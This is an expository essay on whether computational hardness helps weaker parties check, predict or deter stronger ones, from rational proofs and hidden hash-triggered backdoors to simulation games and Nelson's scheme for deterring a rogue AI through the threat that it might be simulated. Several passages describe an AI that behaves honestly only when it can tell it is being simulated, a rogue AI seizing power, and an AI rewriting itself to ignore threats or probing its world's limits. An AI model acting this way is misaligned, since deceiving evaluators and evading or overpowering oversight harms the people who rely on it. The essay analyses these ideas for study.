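| 2 | $0.88 | $1.88 | $1.750 |
| 4 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.500 |

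The correct answer, 1, earns the most on average. In general, if the true share is *p*, reporting *q* instead lowers the solver's average payment by 2(*p* − *q*)². The buyer tests only one assignment, even if the formula has 100 variables. The solver has to commit to its answer before the buyer picks the assignment, because a solver that knew the test result would report 0 or the maximum.

The penalty for a small mistake is tiny. With 100 variables, a number that is off by one costs the solver 2⁻¹⁹⁹ dollars, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. The buyer would have to multiply the payments by about 10⁵⁸ to make that a cent. A solver that pays for its own computing would do better to test a million random assignments and report an estimate, which would typically reduce its payment by less than a twenty-thousandth of a cent. The buyer could have made the same estimate without hiring anyone.

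Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, measure this weakness with the *utility gap*, *u*. If the buyer's budget is *B*, any wrong answer costs the solver at least *B*/*u*, so a small *u* is better for the buyer. For the exact count with 100 variables, *u* is 2²⁰⁰. They describe payment schemes with much smaller gaps for problems that a fast program could solve by asking a few NP questions all at once.

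For a single NP question, the buyer can offer a fixed fee for a "no" and add a bonus for a "yes" with a witness. A solver that has found a witness earns more by handing it over, and a solver that knows none exists can't do better than "no". But a solver can also answer "no" without searching. If one formula in ten has a solution and a thorough search costs $50, the bonus has to exceed $500 to make the search worthwhile.

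Buyers who don't mind a longer exchange can use *interactive proofs*, in which they question the solver over many rounds and catch false claims with high probability. Interactive proofs can also verify exact counts, and they work even if the solver doesn't care about tiny sums of money.

A buyer might also hire someone else to check the answers. *It Takes Two* (2024), a paper on computers that check each other's work on a shared ledger, proves that the checker may have no incentive to check. If the solver is always honest, a checker who reports success without looking is always right, gets the same pay and saves the cost of checking. The buyer can restore the incentive by occasionally submitting a deliberately wrong answer. If a check costs ten cents and one answer in 100 is deliberately wrong, a fine of more than $10 for missing one makes checking worthwhile.

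### Results that are hard to check

P ≠ NP concerns problems whose answers are easy to check, so it does not show that checking work is generally easier than doing it, though some people who want to delegate work to AI systems cite it for that common argument. For tasks outside this class, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Similarly, a seller can quickly multiply two large primes, but a buyer who sees only the product has no known fast way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

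In both cases, the buyer can ask for more than the result. The seller knows the two primes and can hand them over. A buyer who wants a program that stops can insist on one that obviously does, such as a program that never repeats a step. The buyer doesn't need to be able to check every possible result, as long as the seller can produce a good one with evidence the buyer can follow.

This is harder when the quality of a product depends on everything it might do. Suppose a buyer orders a program that mustn't crash on any 64-bit input. An input that makes it crash is a witness to a flaw, which the buyer can confirm by running the program once. But testing every input at a billion a second would take 585 years. The buyer could offer a reward to anyone who finds a flaw, as many software companies do. If nobody claims the reward, the program may have no flaws, or finding one may cost more than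 the reward.

An imperfect check may still be good enough. Reviewers can read scientific papers faster than authors write them, partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. As with agreements between governments, a modest chance of detection can deter cheating if the seller has a reputation to lose, but it does little to protect a buyer if a single missed flaw could ruin them.

A dishonest seller can also deliberately make a flaw hard to find. It could pick a secret string, compute its hash, and write the program so that anyone who enters a string with that hash takes control. Testers who don't know the string would have to invert the hash function to trigger the flaw. The strong seller has then posed the weak buyer a problem with a planted answer. A careful reader of the code might notice the hash comparison, but the seller could disguise it, and practical obfuscation might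 make it impossible to recognise.

The buyer's best protection is to demand a formal proof that the program behaves correctly on every input. Proof checkers such as Lean can check such a proof even when testing every input would take centuries. But the proof may be too hard to produce, and then the buyer has to turn down a program that may be correct. The buyer also has to define correct behaviour precisely. If the definition leaves out a case, a program can pass the check and still do harm in that case.

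## Predictors and simulators made to do the work

A solver can ignore a hard problem unless it wants something from the poser. Sometimes it wants to know the poser's next move, and the poser can make that move depend on the answer to the problem. Suppose a trader with a laptop plans to buy tomorrow if the last digit of a long computation is even, and to sell if it is odd. A bank that wants to trade ahead of the trader has to do the computation too, or guess and be wrong half the time.

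But the trader also needs the answer. If the laptop takes ten minutes, a bank with a million times the computing power can do the same work in 0.6 milliseconds. The trader could choose steps that must run one after another, as in a time-lock puzzle, so that extra machines don't help. Even then, a bank with a processor twice as fast would have the answer five minutes before the trader. Tossing a coin in private works better because no amount of computing reveals the result, so the trader needs a hard computation only when coin tosses are scarce.

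### Prediction by brute force

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes a contest between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, each program outputs 0 or 1 after seeing the other's earlier outputs. The predictor wins if the outputs match and the evader wins if they differ, as in matching pennies.

Hibbard proves that for any computable limit on the evader's running time, a single predictor eventually predicts every evader within that limit without error. In round *n*, the predictor runs every possible evader program of up to *n* bits and discards those that don't fit the evader's moves so far. It then predicts the move made by the first remaining program. Each wrong program can cause only one wrong prediction, because the predictor then discards it. In round 100, the predictor has to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs.

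This is brute force, so the proof works whether or not P equals NP. The same method lets an evader with enough computing power predict the predictor and do the opposite. Only truly random choices are safe, and they win half the rounds against any opponent.

Hibbard also ran experiments with simple programs that looked up their opponent's habits in a table. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost, and over a broad range of settings one side eventually took all the memory. Adding frequent random choices kept the contest balanced. These choices came from an ordinary pseudo-random number generator, which the tables couldn't predict but a stronger program might.

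### Stretching a few coin tosses

In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) calculated how much a player loses by having too few coin tosses. Suppose two players play 1,000 rounds for $1 a round, and one of them has only 900 coin tosses. A predictor with unlimited computing power lists all 2⁹⁰⁰ ways the tosses could come out, and in each round guesses the move implied by most of the outcomes that fit the moves so far.

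If the possibilities are evenly split, the guess is worth nothing, but the player's move eliminates half of them. If they all give the same move, the predictor wins $1 but none are eliminated. Budinich and Fortnow prove that the dollars won plus the halvings of the list average at least one per round. The list can halve at most 900 times, so the predictor wins at least $100 over the 1,000 rounds.

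Finding the majority among 2⁹⁰⁰ possibilities can be as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula. Budinich and Fortnow show that when both players must run in polynomial time, a small number of coin tosses is enough for an approximate equilibrium if and only if one-way functions exist. If they do exist, a player can stretch 1,000 tosses into a million random-looking moves. Here a hard computation does protect the weaker player, but again P ≠ NP alone isn't known to be enough.

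*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends this to every repeated two-player zero-sum game in which the players need to randomise. If one-way functions don't exist, a fast predictor can work out enough about the opponent's few random bits to gain an advantage. But in games where every player has an equilibrium that gives them more than their minmax payoff, a fixed number of random bits is enough for any number of rounds, because players with something to gain from each other can mostly follow a predictable schedule.

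These results assume that the predictor sees only the moves. If it could copy the player's memory, it would have the original 1,000 tosses and could generate the million moves with as little computation as the player uses.

### When it pays to be predictable

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its move in advance. In the main example, a saver can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI. If the AI is honest, the saver and the company gain $25,000 each. If it cheats, the saver loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, the saver expects the AI to cheat and doesn't invest, so neither side gains anything.

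Now suppose the company shares the AI's code, and the saver can pay to simulate it. If the company were always honest, the saver would stop paying for simulations, and the company would then be tempted to cheat. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, the saver runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI without simulating it. Cheating succeeds one time in six and earns the company $25,000 on average, the same as honesty. The company cheats just often enough to make the simulation worth its price.

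| Price of simulating | Chance of cheating | Saver's average gain | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $19,000 | 19% | $1,250 | $25,000 |
| over $20,000 | saver walks away | $0 | $0 |

Raising the price of simulation hurts only the saver until the price reaches $20,000. Above that, cooperation ends and the company loses its $25,000 too. A company would therefore hurt itself by making its AI's decision depend on a $30,000 computation, because the saver could no longer trust it. Cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation, however, because walking away remains an equilibrium at every price above zero if the saver expects the company to cheat.

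A high price of simulating helps the simulated player when its safety depends on a secret. In one game, each player picks a number from 1 to *N*. The simulated player pays 1 if the numbers match and receives 1 if they don't. With *N* = 10, it gains 0.8 on average when the other player has to guess, but loses 1 every time when the other player simulates. The price has to be above 1.8 to prevent that, because the other player gets 1.8 more on average by simulating than by guessing.

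Sometimes both players want simulation to be expensive. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two partners who would each gain 100 from a joint business. One protects the savings with a four-letter password. The other can try to guess it. A correct guess yields 200, but a wrong one leads to jail and a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk. But if simulating the first partner's choice of password costs less than 100, theft becomes more profitable than the joint business, so the first partner refuses to start it.

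Randomness can also destroy trust. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulation that reveals only the odds of each move. In its version of the saver's game, honesty earns each side $20,000, while cheating moves $100,000 from the saver to the company. A company that expects to be simulated can get away with being honest only five times in six, the rate at which the saver breaks even by trusting it. But the simulation is then never worth its price, so the saver stops using it and walks away.

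Trust can return if the saver has a safer option. Suppose the saver can secretly choose partial trust, which earns each side $10,000 if the AI is honest and costs the saver only $25,000 if it cheats. If the AI's honesty falls below about 88%, a saver who has simulated it will switch to partial trust, and the company's average gain will drop from about $29,000 to $12,000. The company therefore mostly keeps the AI's honesty at 88%, and both sides can profit if simulation is cheap enough.

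A company that wants a saver's trust can make its AI easier to analyse or help pay for the simulation, but the saver may analyse the AI carelessly and keep some of the subsidy. The company could also show the saver false code, or change the code afterwards. The method fails if the AI can tell a simulation from reality, because it can then be honest only in the simulation.

### Forcing a simulator to compute

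A participant in an online discussion proposed an experiment to test whether our world is simulated. We would build a physical system whose behaviour is easy to check but very hard to compute, watch it closely, and keep making it larger. Eventually the simulator would have to do an impractical amount of computing or give us a wrong result. If nothing strange happened, the participant argued, we would have evidence that we aren't in a simulation or that P = NP. A reply added a third possibility, a simulator with enormous computing power.

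Another participant later listed conditions for such an experiment:

- A physical process has to find the answer, so that the inhabitants don't do as much computing as the simulator.
- The answer has to be discrete, such as a list of labels, so that the inhabitants can read it exactly.
- No formula or numerical method should give the answer quickly.
- The problem has to work at very large sizes.
- Ideally, nature already solves such problems, so that people can record many cases over several years and decide later which to check.

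The participant's example was a net of labelled strings of different lengths, hung from one corner. The answer is the set of tight strings that stop the lowest knot from falling further. The participant rejected this example because the lengths in a large net would be too close to tell apart. A worse problem is that the tight strings mark the shortest route from the corner to the knot, which ordinary computers can find quickly, so the simulator would have little extra work to do.

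### Who does the work?

If the inhabitants compute the answer themselves, the simulator only has to reproduce what their computers do. A laptop that runs for a day at a billion steps a second does about 8.6 × 10¹³ steps. The simulator has to do at least that many, plus the work of simulating the laptop's parts, but the inhabitants can make it do more only by doing more themselves. If the simulator already tracks every atom, simulating a busy laptop may take no more computation than simulating an idle one.

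Posing a problem with a planted answer doesn't help either. If an inhabitant multiplies two secret primes, the simulator doesn't have to factor the product, because it already simulated the inhabitant choosing the primes.

The experiment therefore needs a physical process that solves hard problems without a computer. Soap films are a popular candidate. Finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points, with extra junctions allowed, is NP-hard. According to folklore, a soap film stretched between pegs quickly settles into this network because the network has the least energy. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson discusses a paper by Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor that used this to argue that P = NP. They reasoned that a computer can simulate the film with only a polynomial slowdown, so the computer can solve the problem quickly too.

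Aaronson tested the folklore that a soap film finds the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, using two glass plates, copper rods for pegs and a tub of soapy water. With three or four pegs, the film usually found the shortest network. It failed more often with more pegs, up to the seven he tried. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a different network, and sometimes the film didn't connect all of them. With four or five pegs, a poor network could take about ten seconds to improve. The film was settling into a *local minimum*, a state that no small change improves. A simulator would only have to follow the film into that local minimum, which is much easier than finding the shortest network.

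Aaronson expects the same difficulty with other systems that settle into low-energy states, such as folding proteins. Natural proteins fold reliably, probably because evolution removed those that didn't. An artificial protein built to represent a hard SAT formula would not have gone through that selection, so there is no reason to expect it to fold quickly into the solution.

Bringsjord and Taylor's argument can also be reversed. If P ≠ NP and a computer can simulate a physical process with only a polynomial slowdown, then the process can't reliably solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Otherwise the computer could solve them by simulating it, also in polynomial time. P ≠ NP is therefore a disadvantage for the inhabitants here, because it rules out the process they want to build, at least in classical physics.

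Quantum physics gives the inhabitants a better chance. Aaronson notes that describing the state of *n* quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 bits that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ ordinary bits. A simulator might find a shorter way to get the right results, but nobody knows a fast one for factoring. The inhabitants could check the factors of a hard 2,048-bit number on a laptop. Finding them would take roughly nine billion steps with Shor's quantum algorithm and about 10³⁵ with the number field sieve.

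To use this, they would need a far larger quantum computer than any yet built, and numbers whose factors nobody had chosen in advance. They would also have to assume that factoring is hard for ordinary computers and that the simulator has no quantum computer.

### How the simulator could get out of it

The simulator could save the state of the world regularly and compute hard results only when someone checks them. If an inhabitant noticed a mistake, the simulator could rewind to a saved state, calculate that result properly, and continue. Suppose the inhabitants record 1,000 results and later check ten. The simulator has to calculate only those ten, plus do whatever computation is needed to rerun the world. Recording results for years and choosing later which to check therefore forces the simulator to do much less work than the inhabitants would hope.

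Editing memories takes even less computation. Instead of factoring a number, the simulator could make the inhabitants remember a successful check. Premise 3 requires the poser to be able to check answers, but here the poser's laptop and brain both run on the solver's machine, so the solver can fake the check however hard the problem is.

A simulator may also have far more computing power than the inhabitants of its simulation. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) points out that each simulation inside another draws its resources from the level above. If every level uses all the power it can get, each must be smaller or simpler than the one above it. The inhabitants could still pose a search too large for a simulator whose universe was like ours. Lloyd estimates that our universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations in its history, and a search through all combinations of 400 bits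 would take more.

But the simulator's universe may have different physical laws, under which problems that are hard for every computer in our universe may be easy. Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, notes that even in our own universe, unknown physics might allow more computing than current theories do.

The inhabitants therefore learn very little from a normal result, and a strange one might just be new physics. When popular articles reported that work on quantum systems by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin had ruled out a simulation, Aaronson replied in *Because you asked* that the hypothesis "remains unfalsifiable". The inhabitants might also not want to succeed, because a simulator faced with an enormous computation can turn the simulation off instead of carrying it out.

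### Nelson's promise to a future AI

Doubt about being in a simulation could be a deterrent. Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, asks how people could influence a hostile AI that they had no power over. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two engineers builds the first powerful AI. One would build a friendly AI, and the other would accidentally build a rogue AI that cares only about its own reward.

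Before the toss, people promise that a friendly AI will later run the rogue AI in a simulation, with the same observations it would have had in reality. If the simulated AI treats people well, it gets its reward. If not, the friendly AI shuts it off. A rogue AI that reads about this promise can't tell whether it is real or simulated.

Nelson gives the rogue AI a payoff of 1 for taking over without regard for people, and 0.999 for taking over but leaving them reasonably free. If *s* is the chance that it is in the simulation, being ruthless earns 1 − *s* on average, so the AI does better by leaving people reasonably free if *s* is greater than 0.001. Suppose there is only a 1% chance of a friendly AI, which would simulate one rogue AI drawn at random from the designs that people might have built. If a rogue AI thinks it is equally likely to be any copy with its observations, it should put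 *s* at about 1%, ten times the threshold.

This proposal rests on commitment, and the rogue AI doesn't have to solve anything, so the promise would work just as well if P = NP. But hard computation is a threat to the proposal. In a comment on *Things that could go wrong* (Nelson, 2007), Nelson passes on a correspondent's objection that the rogue AI might deliberately use more and more computing power to test whether its world has a limit. This is the same as the inhabitants' experiment, with the rogue AI as the inhabitant. The friendly AI would then have to supply that power, fake the results or find some way to deter the test.

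The AI also has to want the promised reward. An AI that wants to finish one particular calculation can do so inside a simulation, but one that wants as many real paperclips as possible may place no value on simulated ones. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (Nelson, 2012) adds that an AI might ignore all coercion as a matter of policy, or believe that it is more likely to be in some other kind of simulation with different rewards.

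### Who commits first?

Another forum participant objected that the rogue AI could change its own program before looking at the outside world, so that it could never understand such threats. The people making the promise would find that the simulated AI had done the same. The AI would have committed first, and they would gain nothing by threatening it. But the participant added that the AI might decide not to make this change if people would punish it either way.

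A reply turned this into an inequality. Let *P*_b be the AI's chance of reaching its goal if it destroys humanity, *P*_g its chance if it spares humanity, and *P*_n the chance that it is not in a simulation. An AI that makes itself ignore threats succeeds only outside the simulation, so it should do this only if

*P*_b × *P*_n > *P*_g.

With *P*_b = 0.99 and *P*_g = 0.98, the AI should make the change only if it thinks the chance of a simulation is below about 1%. With Nelson's payoffs, the threshold is 0.1%, the same as before. Changing its program gives the AI no advantage over ignoring the threat, as long as the punishment comes either way.

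The inequality therefore assumes the point in dispute, that people would punish an AI they could no longer influence. By the time a friendly AI could run the simulation, the danger would have passed. Punishing the simulated AI would use computing power and protect nobody, so the threat has the same weakness as Bob's threat to factor any number Alice sends. Nelson wanted the promise to be easy to keep, using no more than about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's later resources. But his 2012 list includes the possibility that people lose interest in keeping it, or keep it in a trivial way that has no effect. In 2007 he thought the plan would probably fail but might still be worth trying, given what was at stake.
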